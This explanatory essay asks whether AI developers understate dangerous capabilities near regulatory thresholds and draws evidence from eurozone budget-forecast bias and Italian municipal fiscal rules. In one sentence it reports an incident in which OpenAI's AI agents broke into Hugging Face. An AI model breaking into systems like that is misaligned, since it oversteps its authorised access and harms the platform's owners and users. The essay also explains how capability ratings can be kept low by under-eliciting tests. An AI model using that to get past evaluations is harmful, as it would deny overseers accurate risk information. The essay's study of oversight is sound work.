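# Do AI developers underestimate dangerous capabilities when thresholds trigger obligations?

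## What is the question, and why look at public budgets to answer it?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Under several laws and company policies, a developer whose model scores above a preset threshold may have to add safeguards, delay the release or report to a regulator. The developer often runs the tests and judges the results itself, even though it would face these obligations if it rated the danger as high. This is a reason to suspect that the ratings are too low, but there is little direct evidence, partly because the practice is only a few years old. Governments have been in a similar position for longer. They forecast their own deficits, budget rules limit those deficits, and economists have compared the forecasts with the actual results.

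### From a test result to a duty

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in an unreleased model called Astra. Under a definition OpenAI had written beforehand, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The company had rated earlier models "High", the level below.

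The finding led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It is unclear how much of this response was due to the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced narrower access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, at first only for a group of testers. OpenAI released the model on 3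 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

A *threshold* is a line set in advance that triggers duties when crossed. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* begins with an everyday example, the number of hot days that make a heatwave. Some AI thresholds are based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training to pick out models with systemic risk (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). OpenAI's Critical level is a *capability threshold*, because it is defined by what the model can do.

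A *safety framework* sets out a developer's capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on these documents.

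A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do in a dangerous field. For example, testers might build an imitation of a company's network and see whether the model can get in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such assessments as checks for capabilities that the developer has specified in advance, and says the findings inform later decisions. The *self-assessment* is the developer's subsequent judgement about whether the model has crossed the threshold, as in OpenAI's announcement about Astra. This is a separate step because a test yields something like a success rate, and someone still has to decide whether that rate amounts to "many hardened systems".

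*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. A model that fails to enter the imitation network with one attempt and a short instruction may succeed with a hundred attempts, better software tools and some extra training on similar tasks. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with full elicitation. Elicitation takes time and money, and the tester chooses how much of it to do. A developer can therefore get a low rating by stopping early, without falsifying anything.

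### Deficits and the three per cent limit

A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it takes in. Economists state the deficit as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, to compare large countries with small ones. In a country with a GDP of €500 billion, a deficit of €15 billion is 3% of GDP. An agreement called the Stability and Growth Pact sets 3% as the limit for countries that use the euro.

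The *forecast* is the figure a government predicts, and the *outturn* is the figure statisticians later record. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) calculates the forecast error by subtracting the actual budget balance from the forecast balance. If a government predicts a deficit of 2% of GDP (a balance of −2) and ends up with 4% (a balance of −4), the error is −2 − (−4) = +2. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. Forecasts can be imprecise without being biased if their errors cancel out over the years. *Optimism bias* means that the errors lean, on average, towards the result that suits the forecaster.

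The 3% limit gives a government a reason to make its deficit forecasts optimistic. EU members must send the European Commission a budget programme every year, with forecasts for at least three years ahead. A finance ministry with a deficit of 4% of GDP can cut spending or raise taxes, which voters dislike, or it can forecast that the deficit will soon shrink without either. Frankel and Schreger found that euro governments over the limit tended to predict rapid improvements that did not happen. Compared with forecasts by European countries outside the euro that were also over 3%, their forecasts for the following year were too optimistic by an extra 1.7% of GDP or so.

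Many countries have responded to forecasts of this sort by setting up a *fiscal council*, an independent public body that makes or checks the budget forecasts and monitors compliance with the budget rules, but has no power over the budget. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, for example, produces the official forecasts, while ministers still decide taxes and spending. Frankel and Schreger found less bias in euro countries where an independent institution supplied the forecasts. The budget comparison is appealing for AI largely because governments have already tried a remedy.

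### How far the two cases match

The main difference between the cases is that statisticians record a deficit within about a year of the period it covers, but nobody may ever record what a model could truly do.

| | Public budgets | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The finance ministry | The developer's own staff |
| What they measure | The deficit in a coming year, as a share of GDP | What a model can do in a dangerous field |
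| What crossing the threshold costs | Reprimands and embarrassment, in theory sanctions, and pressure to cut spending or raise taxes | Safeguards, delay, narrower access, reports to a regulator |
| Who checks | The European Commission and, in many countries, a fiscal council | Often only the developer, sometimes an outside assessor |
| When the truth comes out | Within about a year | Perhaps never |

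The last row matters most because the whole budget literature depends on it. Statisticians revise outturns after first publication, but every forecast can eventually be compared with a number that the finance ministry did not choose. Capability ratings have no guaranteed check of this kind. A rating is shown to be too low if someone later draws more out of the model than the developer did, or if criminals use it for something the developer thought it could not do. It is harder to show that a rating was not too low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research needs, acknowledges that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability. A low rating that nobody has refuted may be correct, or nobody may have tried hard enough to refute it. Even years without an attack would settle little, because safeguards may have prevented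 one, or the people who wanted to attack may have used a different model.

Deficit forecasts also differ in kind from capability ratings. A deficit forecast concerns the future, and a government can miss it through bad luck, such as a recession. A capability rating concerns a model that already exists, though it involves some forecasting too, because the developer has to judge what skilled outsiders will manage to do with the model after release, using tools that may not exist yet. Still, a developer has less room than a finance ministry to blame events for an error, and it can more easily stop testing before it finds a dangerous capability.

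Neither public budgeting nor AI development started with strong outside checks. Frankel and Schreger remark that a country with a national budget rule is "grading its own homework", since branches of the same government make the forecast and enforce the rule. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders oversees the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic moved some way towards outside review in April 2026, when it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, though the company still selects them.

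### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Developers underestimate dangerous capabilities" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. Suppose cyber ability ran on a scale from 0 to 100, with a threshold at 70.

The mildest claim is that developers' capability ratings contain errors that average out to zero. For example, of two models whose true ability is 60, one might be rated 55 and the other 65. Anyone who has read about the state of capability testing will accept this. Such errors justify a safety margin below the threshold, but they are no reason to distrust developers in particular.

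A stronger claim is that developers' ratings tend to be too low. For example, models with true capabilities of 30, 50 and 72 get ratings of 25, 45 and 67. This could happen without any conflict of interest, because an incomplete test usually misses abilities and seldom shows ones the model lacks. An outside assessor with the same tools and the same two weeks would probably make the same mistake. Better elicitation would help, whoever does it.

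The strongest claim is that developers rate capabilities too low because a threshold is near. Models at 30 and 50 would get accurate ratings, while a model at 72 would get a 68. In that case the obligation itself distorts the measurement, and the natural remedy is to change who measures or who checks. This can happen without deliberate deceit. Frankel and Schreger write of "wishful thinking", and a team that is tired, late and two points under the threshold may sincerely believe it has tested enough.

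Only this last claim matches the budget finding. Frankel and Schreger found that official forecasts in most of the countries they studied were too optimistic, which corresponds to errors that lean one way in general. Their more telling result is that euro governments' errors, which much of the time were comparable with those of other European governments, became much larger once a country was over the 3% limit. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast a breach of the limit two years ahead, although actual breaches were not rare. To show the same thing for AI, one would need to show that developers understated capabilities more near a threshold than far from it, or more where crossing the threshold brought obligations than where it did not. Finding a model that was more capable than its developer had said would not be enough.

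OpenAI rated its own model, Astra, above a threshold and accepted the obligations that followed, so developers don't always place their models below thresholds. But this is only one rating, and wrong ratings below a threshold are harder to spot because their announcements read just like those for correct ones.

### What experts expect

When actual results are not available, one can ask experts, as Schuett and colleagues did between mid-September and mid-October 2024. They invited 379 experts, most of them from a network that advises the OECD, and 166 took part, though many skipped questions. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

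The statement with the highest average agreement in the survey, at 1.56, was that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors. The second highest, at 1.54, was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Another statement was that AI companies may "(intentionally or unintentionally) downplay the risks" of their systems to stay below risk thresholds. It is closer to the question of whether a model falls above or below a threshold, and it averaged 1.44 among about 118 respondents.

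These figures measure opinion, not how developers behave. The wording also makes agreement easy, because a respondent who thinks downplaying is possible but uncommon can strongly agree that companies "may" do it. The statement refers to risk thresholds, which the survey defines by the probability and severity of harm, so it applies to capability thresholds only by analogy. Respondents did not reject self-assessment either. The idea that companies should assess their own systems against thresholds scored 0.79, compared with 1.28 for verification by accredited third parties, and respondents could support both.

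Private-sector respondents agreed less than others that a company exceeding a capability threshold should notify an independent public body (an average of 0.5 against 1.33). The confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 0.3 to 1.35, as expected with only about 25 private-sector respondents. They also agreed less that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (0.67 against 1.46). Self-interest would explain both gaps, but so would greater familiarity with the tests and the burden of reporting. The private-sector respondents also did not all come from the handful of companies that build the most advanced models, since the participants who agreed to be named include people from PwC and IBM.

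## Do official budget forecasts turn optimistic when budget rules bind?

The experts in that survey could only give their opinions of what developers do, but economists can measure the bias in public budget forecasts. A budget rule *binds* when it would force a government to act differently now, as the 3% limit does for a euro country with a deficit of 4.5% of GDP. If the limit distorts forecasts, those governments' forecasts should be more optimistic than the forecasts of governments safely under the limit, and of governments with equally large deficits but no limit.

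### A general lean towards optimism

Frankel (2011) compared official forecasts with actual results in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They also overestimated economic growth, by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same horizons, and the bias was stronger in booms. These findings are summarised in Frankel and Schreger (2012), *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules*, the working paper behind their 2013 article.

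When a government overestimates growth, it tends to underestimate its deficit. Suppose it expects a GDP of €500 billion, collects 42% of GDP in revenue and plans to spend €225 billion, or 45%, so it forecasts a deficit of 3%. If GDP turns out 1% lower and the government leaves spending alone, revenue falls to about €208 billion and the deficit rises to almost 3.5% of GDP. Jonung and Larch (2004), in *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, argue that governments are slow to adjust spending when growth disappoints, so optimism about growth tends to lead to larger deficits. They also think this optimism is politically useful, because it makes the budget look better in advance and lets the government blame bad luck afterwards.

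Forecast bias varies widely between countries. In the data that Frankel and Schreger used, Greece overestimated its budget balance one year ahead by an average of 4.7% of GDP and Germany by 0.5%, while Finland and Canada underestimated theirs. In 2000 the Greek government forecast a deficit below 2% of GDP for the next year, below 1% for the year after, and then a surplus. The actual deficit was between 4% and 5%. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016), the government responded by changing its forecasts rather than its policies, and its forecasts remained too optimistic every year for a decade.

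This evidence does not yet show that the 3% limit contributes to optimistic forecasts. The United States has no such limit, and its government overestimated the budget balance by 0.4% of GDP one year ahead and 2.1% three years ahead.

### What being over 3% adds

Frankel and Schreger compared euro countries with European countries outside the euro, such as Sweden and Switzerland, to find the effect of the limit. All EU members have nominally accepted the limit, but only euro members face penalties or pressure for exceeding it. The sample includes 17 countries with at least ten years of data, with 243 forecasts one year ahead and 210 two years ahead. From 1999, the EU countries' forecasts come from their annual budget programmes. The actual figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

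A hypothetical euro country with a deficit of 4.5% of GDP forecasts a deficit of 2.8% for the following year and then records 4.4%. The forecast error is −2.8 − (−4.4) = +1.6% of GDP. The government predicted an improvement of 1.7 points, enough to bring the deficit under the limit, and achieved 0.1. These numbers are not extreme. The working paper's estimates for all 17 countries, including those outside the euro, imply that a government with a 4.5% deficit and an economy on its normal trend would forecast about 3.2% and record about 4.3%.

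An error of +1.6 could therefore be the ordinary optimism of any government with a large deficit. A regression can separate this from the effect of the limit. In simplified form, it is:

error = *a* + *b* × (over 3%) + *c* × (in the euro) + *d* × (in the euro and over 3%)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the country when it makes the forecast, and 0 otherwise. The full equation also controls for whether the economy is above or below its trend and includes a separate term for each year to absorb shocks that hit every country. The coefficient *b* is the extra optimism of a non-euro country over 3%, and *c* is the extra optimism of a euro country under 3%. The interaction coefficient, *d*, measures how much more being over 3% adds to optimism inside the euro than outside it.

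The working paper's estimates for one year ahead give the following errors, in percent of GDP, relative to a country that is outside the euro and under the limit:

| | Deficit up to 3% | Deficit over 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the euro | 0 | +0.99 |
| In the euro | −0.14 | +2.49 |

Being over the 3% limit adds 0.99 to forecast bias outside the euro and 2.63 inside it, a difference (*d*) of 1.64. For forecasts two years ahead, *d* is 2.08, but that estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Euro governments under the limit were not measurably more biased than others, as the estimated difference of −0.14 is well within the margin of error around zero.

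In the published article, Frankel and Schreger added a control for the size of the current deficit, because countries over 3% have larger deficits and governments in general expect large deficits to shrink. With this control, *d* is slightly higher, at 1.77 one year ahead and 2.16 two years ahead. The gap in optimism between euro and non-euro countries that are both over the limit is *c* + *d*, although Frankel and Schreger describe it as *d* alone. For an economy on trend, this gap is about 1.5% of GDP in the working paper and 1.2% in the article.

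Another check in the article gives less support for a jump at 3%. When Frankel and Schreger also let the effect of deficit size differ between euro and other countries, *d* fell to 0.20 one year ahead and 1.32 two years ahead, neither distinguishable from zero. One year ahead, each additional 1% of GDP of deficit was associated with 0.27% more optimism in euro countries than elsewhere. They reply that the two variables are highly correlated, and that on either reading euro countries with large deficits made much more optimistic forecasts than other countries. This is true, but it doesn't show whether the limit was responsible. Optimism might grow with the deficit because getting back under 3% becomes more painful, or because high-deficit euro countries had some other weakness.

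### Forecasts that stopped at the limit

The forecasts themselves are better evidence that the 3% figure mattered. For 1999 to 2007, before the financial crisis, Frankel and Schreger counted how often governments forecast a deficit over 3% and how often they actually ran one.

| | Forecasts | Breaches forecast | Breaches that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro, one year ahead | 94 | 8 | 30 |
| Euro, two years ahead | 82 | 1 | 28 |
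| Euro, three years ahead | 70 | 0 | 24 |
| Non-euro, one year ahead | 115 | 5 | 8 |
| Non-euro, two years ahead | 93 | 5 | 8 |
| Non-euro, three years ahead | 53 | 2 | 10 |

Forecasting two years ahead, euro governments predicted one breach of the 3% deficit limit and had 28, while governments outside the euro predicted five and had eight. None of the five predicted breaches happened, but governments outside the euro were willing to publish deficit forecasts above 3%.

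Some of the gap in the euro countries could arise even if the forecasts were honest, because forecasts are central guesses, which vary less than results do. A ministry that honestly expects a deficit of 2.7% every year will exceed 3% in some years without ever forecasting that it would.

Private forecasters also make central guesses, but they have no reason to fear a reprimand from the Commission. In their 2016 paper, Frankel and Schreger used the average of the private forecasts that Consensus Economics collects monthly. Private forecasts of euro countries' deficits continued past 3% without a break, and private forecasters who predicted a breach were usually right. A government that wanted to impress voters or encourage businesses would have reason to shade its forecast at any level of deficit, so a break in official forecasts at exactly 3% suggests that governments were gaming the EU's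 procedure.

This comparison is narrow, however, because among the countries that used the euro before 2007, the dataset has private budget forecasts only for France, Germany and Italy. It leaves out Greece, Ireland and Portugal, whose official forecasts were the most optimistic. Gilbert and de Jong (2014) provide some separate support. They found that even the Commission's forecasts leaned towards optimism when a euro country's deficit came near the limit.

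### The crisis and bad luck

The regressions use data up to 2011, which includes the financial crisis. In 2009 the average error one year ahead reached 3.9% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger accept that the crisis hit the euro countries over the limit particularly hard and that their estimates partly reflect this, but they note that the year terms remove the crisis's average effect on budgets. They also ran a simpler regression that stops in 2007. In those years, when a euro country's deficit was larger by 1% of GDP, its forecasts were more optimistic by 0.38% of GDP, both one and two years ahead. Outside the euro, the figures were below 0.1% and indistinguishable from zero. This shows that the crisis did not create the link between deficits and optimism in the euro area, but the regression tests the effect of the deficit's size, not of exceeding the 3% limit.

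The year terms do not help if countries already in trouble suffer worse shocks than their neighbours in the same year. Ireland's budget balance was once 19.6% of GDP worse than forecast a year earlier, and in a sample of 17 countries one such case can move the results. The sample is small partly because Frankel and Schreger left out most Central and Eastern European countries, whose forecasts came almost entirely from the crisis years. Their margins of error allow for a country's forecast errors to be correlated across years, but this method is more reliable with many more than 17 countries.

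Comparing official forecasts with private ones is a better answer to the argument from bad luck, because an unforeseen shock would surprise private forecasters too. Frankel and Schreger found that official forecasts of the budget balance were higher than private ones by an average of 0.26% of GDP one year ahead and 0.48% two years ahead. Luck cannot explain these gaps, because the comparison doesn't use actual balances. The gaps are far smaller than the 1.6% or 2% from the regressions, but they are averages over all the countries in the sample, including those with no reason to worry about the limit. They also vary by country: two years ahead, the Italian government overestimated its balance by 1.55% of GDP and private forecasters by 0.67%, while the German government's forecasts were about as accurate as private ones.

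### Elections

If governments deliberately bias their forecasts, they should do it most when the political reward is greatest, such as before elections. Brück and Stephan (2006), in *Do Eurozone Countries Cheat with their Budget Deficit Forecasts?*, conclude that eurozone governments have manipulated their deficit forecasts before elections since the Stability and Growth Pact was introduced.

*The political economy of EDP fiscal forecasts* (Pina and Venes, 2007) found a similar change over time in the current-year forecasts that 15 EU governments sent to the Commission each spring from 1994 to 2006. Elections affected forecast errors most when the government lost and its opponents reported the result. After the Pact took effect in 1999, but not before, the recorded balance in such cases fell short of the forecast by an extra 1.2% of GDP, approximately. The outgoing government may have been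 too optimistic, but a new government also has an interest in making its predecessor's last year look bad, and the data cannot fully separate these explanations.

Pina and Venes also found that governments tended to underestimate their deficits in the run-up to the EU formally declaring them excessive, but that this tendency disappeared afterward. We would expect this pattern if governments were trying to avoid the declaration, but the evidence comes from very few cases.

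Their results also limit the general claim that official forecasts are optimistic. Ten of the 15 governments were too cautious on average about the year already under way. A finance ministry in March knows a good deal about the current year, and the actual figures will soon reveal a bad forecast. It has more room for optimism when forecasting two or three years ahead.

### Shading the recorded figures

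So far we have judged forecasts against the reported outcome, but governments can influence that too. Suppose a government gives €5 billion to a loss-making state railway. The deficit rises by €5 billion if the government records the money as a subsidy, but stays the same if it records the money as a purchase of shares from which it expects a market return. If the government borrows the money, its debt rises by €5 billion in both cases.

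Economists call the difference between the rise in a government's debt and its deficit the *stock-flow adjustment*. It often has innocent causes, such as a delay between selling a licence and using the proceeds to repay debt, and most of these should cancel out over the years. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006) report in *What do deficits tell us about debt?* that in many countries the adjustments did not cancel out. By 2003, Greece's debt exceeded the sum of its earlier debt and its deficits since 1980 by 43% of GDP, and Germany's by 15%. Finland had the largest gap, at 64%, but it had used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt.

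The timing of stock-flow adjustments is more suspicious than their total size. In the 15 countries then in the EU, adjustments and deficits were unrelated from 1980 to 1997, with a correlation of −0.03. From 1998 to 2003, when the Pact applied, the correlation was −0.53, so low recorded deficits tended to come with large increases in debt that the deficits did not explain. In a regression that controlled for other influences, an additional 1% of GDP in adjustments was associated with a recorded deficit that was lower by 0.25% of GDP.

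Von Hagen and Wolff also looked at whether the adjustments grew more where the limit was likely to bind. Where debt rose by more than 3% of GDP in a year, the average adjustment rose from 2.2% of GDP before the Pact to 3.0% under it. In other cases it rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. This comparison is rough, because a large adjustment itself helps push the rise in debt above 3%. A government that invests its surpluses, as Finland did, would also produce a negative correlation without hiding anything. However, the main regression result held when von Hagen and Wolff left out Finland, Sweden and Luxembourg, and again when they left out Greece.

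Creative accounting complicates the forecast evidence, because measured errors depend on whether forecasts are compared with the first published budget outcomes or with revised ones. Frankel and Schreger used revised figures because the original ones were not available for their whole dataset, so their forecast errors can include later corrections to the accounts as well as mistakes about the economy. Pina and Venes used the first published figures, which showed Greek forecasts to be too optimistic by only 0.4% of GDP on average, compared with 4.7% in Frankel and Schreger's data. The two studies cover different years and use forecasts made at different times, so revisions may explain only part of this gap. But Greece had misreported some of its deficits, and when a government adjusts the reported outcome to match its forecast, revised figures are a better test of the forecast's accuracy.

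## Why would a rule bend a forecast, and when does it make forecasts better?

Euro-area governments made more optimistic forecasts once their deficits were over 3% of GDP, but the size of an error does not show how the finance ministry arrived at it. A minister may have demanded a better number, or the forecasters may have believed it themselves. The difference matters because the threat of a penalty deters a lie more easily than an honest misjudgement. Budget rules do not always make forecasts worse. Italian towns forecast more accurately after their rules became stricter.

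### How an optimistic number comes about

*Deliberate shading* is when a government publishes a forecast other than its best estimate. Frankel and Schreger expected euro governments to "shade their forecasts into the permissible range" and later blame any breach on events outside their control.

*Wishful judgement* can bend a forecast without any such intention. Suppose a ministry's central estimate is a deficit of €16 billion in a country with a GDP of €500 billion, or 3.2%. Tax revenue from growth, revenue from a campaign against tax evasion, and interest on the debt could each turn out €1 billion better or worse than estimated. If the forecasters pick the favourable end each time, the deficit falls to €13 billion, or 2.6%. An outside expert could not call any one of these assumptions absurd. But if each item is equally likely to turn out better or worse, and the three are unrelated, there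 is only a one in eight chance that all three turn out better.

A ministry can also bias someone else's forecast by selectively passing on information. The European Commission makes its own forecasts for every member state, but its staff consult national officials, who know more about matters such as recent tax receipts. Those officials can report good news promptly and bad news late. Gilbert and de Jong (2014), in *Does the Stability and Growth Pact induce a bias in the EC's fiscal forecasts?*, tested for this in the Commission's spring forecasts for the current year. They could not observe governments' private expectations, so they used the previous year's data, such as the trade position and the budget record, to estimate which governments expected to breach the 3% limit. After allowing for growth surprises and bank rescues, they found that the Commission's forecasts for euro countries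 that expected a breach were too optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP. They found no clear bias for countries outside the euro. Selective information would explain this, but so would political pressure on the Commission's own staff.

Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, split an outside forecaster's error into ordinary technical error, error from lacking the government's private information, and political bias absorbed from the government's figures. The Commission therefore cannot solve the problem by ignoring what governments tell it, because it would lose their information along with their bias. In data on 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007, Merola and Pérez found that forecasts by the Commission and the OECD also became more optimistic around elections. *Political Biases* (2020), a study of German tax revenue forecasts, mentions that bias can also survive the involvement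 of outside experts because they have an incentive to stay close to the consensus.

The timing of forecast errors could help distinguish deliberate shading from wishful thinking. *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Cipullo and Reslow, 2022) found that governments in the United States, Britain and Sweden overestimated short-term growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points ahead of elections. This fits deliberate shading, but people may also become more hopeful when more depends on the result. Internal documents would be more conclusive, because a ministry that shades its forecast probably has a less flattering estimate in its files, which a ministry that believes its own forecast would not have.

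Shading should shrink when forecasters are more likely to be caught and penalized, but errors they don't know they are making should shrink less, because they have less reason to fear being caught. Selective information should mislead outsiders who rely on the ministry more than it misleads those who use public data. Frankel and Schreger found that private forecasters did foresee breaches of the 3% limit, so honest ignorance is a poor explanation for the official forecasts. But we can't tell from this whether the ministries were shading their forecasts or believed them out of hope.

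### A simple model of shading

A simple model illustrates when an assessor would benefit from deliberately shading an estimate. The assessor has an honest estimate *s* of some quantity, such as a deficit or a test score, and must report a figure. Reporting at or above a threshold *T* brings duties that impose a burden *C* on the assessor. The expected penalty for misreporting by a distance *d* is *k·d*²/2, which grows disproportionately as the misstatement gets larger. The value of *k* is higher when detection is more likely or the punishment is worse.

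An assessor whose estimate is below *T* has no reason to misreport. One whose estimate is at or above *T* can avoid the duties most cheaply by reporting a figure just under the threshold, so *d* is approximately *s* − *T*. Shading pays if it costs less than the duties:

*k*(*s* − *T*)²/2 < *C*, which means *s* < *T* + √(2*C*/*k*)

With *T* = 50, *C* = 8 and *k* = 1, the square root is 4, so the assessor understates any estimate from 50 to 54.

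| Honest estimate | Cost of shading | Cost of the duties | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | – | – | 49 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 8 | Just under 50 |
| 53 | 4.5 | 8 | Just under 50 |
| 54 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 56 | 18 | 8 | 56 |

If many assessors behave like this, their reports will show *bunching*, an excess of values just on the favourable side of the threshold. There will be a gap between 50 and 54, and reports above 54 will be honest. Less burdensome duties or more likely detection would narrow the range in which shading is worthwhile, but only slowly because of the square root. Halving the range from 4 points to 2 would require cutting *C* from 8 to 2 or raising *k* from 1 to 4. If nobody checks, *k* is close to zero and almost any understatement is worthwhile.

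The euro forecasts only partly fit the model. Governments avoided forecasting deficits over 3%, as it predicts. But their optimism grew with the size of the deficit, whereas the model predicts that governments far over the limit will be honest. A low *k* could explain this, since governments could blame the economy for a missed forecast and usually faced little more than embarrassment. The model still cannot explain why Greece forecast a deficit below 1% and then a surplus, when a forecast of 2.9% would have satisfied the limit. The Greek government presumably also wanted to impress voters or lenders, or to show the Commission steady progress.

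### Italian towns on either side of 5,000 inhabitants

The best evidence that rules can improve forecasts comes from Italy, where legislation unintentionally created something close to an experiment. In 1999 the Italian parliament put all municipalities under a Domestic Stability Pact, which limited their deficits. From 2001 it exempted those with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. In 2002 it tightened the rules for the rest, limiting the growth of their deficits to 2.5% and of their current spending to 6%. Municipalities that broke the rules faced a ban on hiring permanent staff and cuts in central government funding.

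In *Fiscal rules and budget forecast errors of Italian municipalities*, Picchio and Santolini (2020) compared municipalities just below 5,000 residents with those just above. A town of 4,900 people should be much like a town of 5,100, apart from the rules. However, mayors above the line earn more, and the better pay attracts more educated candidates, who may run the budget differently. This pay difference already existed in 1999 and 2000, when the pact applied to municipalities of all sizes. Picchio and Santolini therefore subtracted the gap in forecast errors at the line in those years from the gap in later years. The remainder should be the effect of the change in the rules, provided that the effect of mayors' pay stayed the same.

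The exemption alone made no measurable difference to forecast errors in 2001, when towns still under the pact could borrow more cheaply if they complied but faced no real penalty if they failed. After the tightening, from 2002 to 2004, errors just below the line were larger, relative to those just above it, by 15 percentage points for revenue and 12 for expenditure. These are increases of 26% and 22% on the average errors before the reform. The estimates for 2002 alone are similar, at 27% and 20%.

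Picchio and Santolini measured error as the gap between forecast and outturn, as a share of the forecast, regardless of which was higher. A town that forecasts revenue of €10 million has an error of 50% whether it collects €5 million or €15 million. This measure doesn't distinguish optimistic forecasts from pessimistic ones, but that hardly matters for the totals, because every municipality in the sample overestimated both its revenue and its spending. Outturns averaged about half of the forecasts. The law required balanced budgets on paper, so a town that wanted to announce an ambitious building programme also had to forecast the money to pay for it, for instance from loans it never took out or property it never sold. A town needed the council's approval to spend more than planned, but faced no penalty for spending less.

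The result is less certain than the headline percentages suggest. The margin of error for the revenue estimate runs from roughly 3 to 27 points. In 1999 and 2000, errors were about 8 points larger just above the line than just below it, so about half of the estimated revenue effect comes from that earlier gap disappearing. The gaps after 2002 are not, on their own, statistically distinguishable from zero. Revenue forecasts may also have become more accurate because towns under the pact collected more tax, as earlier research found, rather than because they planned more realistically. The 2002 reform limited current spending, but forecasts of current spending did not improve relative to those of exempt towns. The improvement in spending forecasts came from investment.

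A later reform offers a better test of whether the plans themselves changed. Until 2005 the pact did not limit investment spending. The government then extended the pact to cover it, again only for municipalities above 5,000 inhabitants. *Fiscal rules and the reliability of public investment plans* (Mancini and Tommasino, 2023) compares planned and actual investment on either side of that threshold. Municipalities had been carrying out only a little over half of the investment they planned. The new limits reduced this over-optimism by about a third. Higher tax collection cannot explain the reduction, because it came mostly from towns planning less, while actual investment barely changed.

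Mancini and Tommasino think mayors inflate their plans because voters notice a promised school or road much more than they notice whether it gets built. A limit on actual spending makes an extravagant promise harder to believe, and so less useful to the mayor. In the working paper behind the article, Mancini and Tommasino found that forecasts of capital revenue also became more accurate. This fits their explanation, because a mayor who announces fewer projects has less need to overstate the revenue that would fund them.

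### Evidence from other rules

Picchio and Santolini's review of the research describes similar findings from Swiss cantons. Chatagny (2015) found that strict budget rules weakened the influence of finance ministers' political ideology on errors in tax forecasts. Luechinger and Schaltegger (2013) found that rules reduced the probability of a projected deficit by about 28% and of an actual deficit by about 15%. These two figures are harder to interpret, because a larger fall in projected deficits would make forecasts more accurate if cantons had been projecting too many deficits, but less accurate if they had been projecting too few.

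Frankel and Schreger examined rules that European countries imposed on themselves, in addition to the euro's 3% limit. They used a European Commission index that scores each rule on its legal basis, how easily the government can change its targets, who monitors it, how it is enforced and how much media attention it gets. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant no national budget balance rule and 1 meant a rule as strong as Britain's former "Golden Rule", which allowed borrowing only for investment.

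National rules had no statistically significant effect on forecast bias across all the countries, but the estimated effect was large among euro countries over the 3% limit. Without a national rule, such a country's optimistic bias about the next year was larger by 3.6% of GDP than that of a country outside the euro and under the limit. A rule of strength 1 would lower this by 3.8 points, removing the extra bias, while a rule half as strong would leave about 1.7 points.

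The estimate is imprecise, significant only at the 10% level. Britain had the strongest rule in the sample but was not in the euro, so the calculation extrapolates to a euro country with a rule that strong, which the data do not contain. Frankel and Schreger also warn that countries that value honest forecasts may be more likely to adopt strict rules. Still, their result makes it hard to argue that adding a rule always adds bias.

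Some rules within individual countries have been associated with worse forecasts. Picchio and Santolini cite Rullán and Villalonga (2018), who concluded that deficit targets had most likely distorted the budget forecasts of Spain's regions. So whether a rule is national or European cannot fully explain why some rules are associated with better forecasts and others with worse ones.

### Judging the forecast or judging the outturn

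A more promising explanation is that the rules applied to different figures. In the model above, the assessor avoids the duties by reporting a low number. Suppose instead that the cost *C* depends on the actual deficit. A government that forecasts a deficit of 2.9% and ends up with 4.4% then faces the same *C* as one that forecast 4.4%. Shading the forecast doesn't reduce *C*, so if being found out would do the government any harm, its best choice is to forecast honestly.

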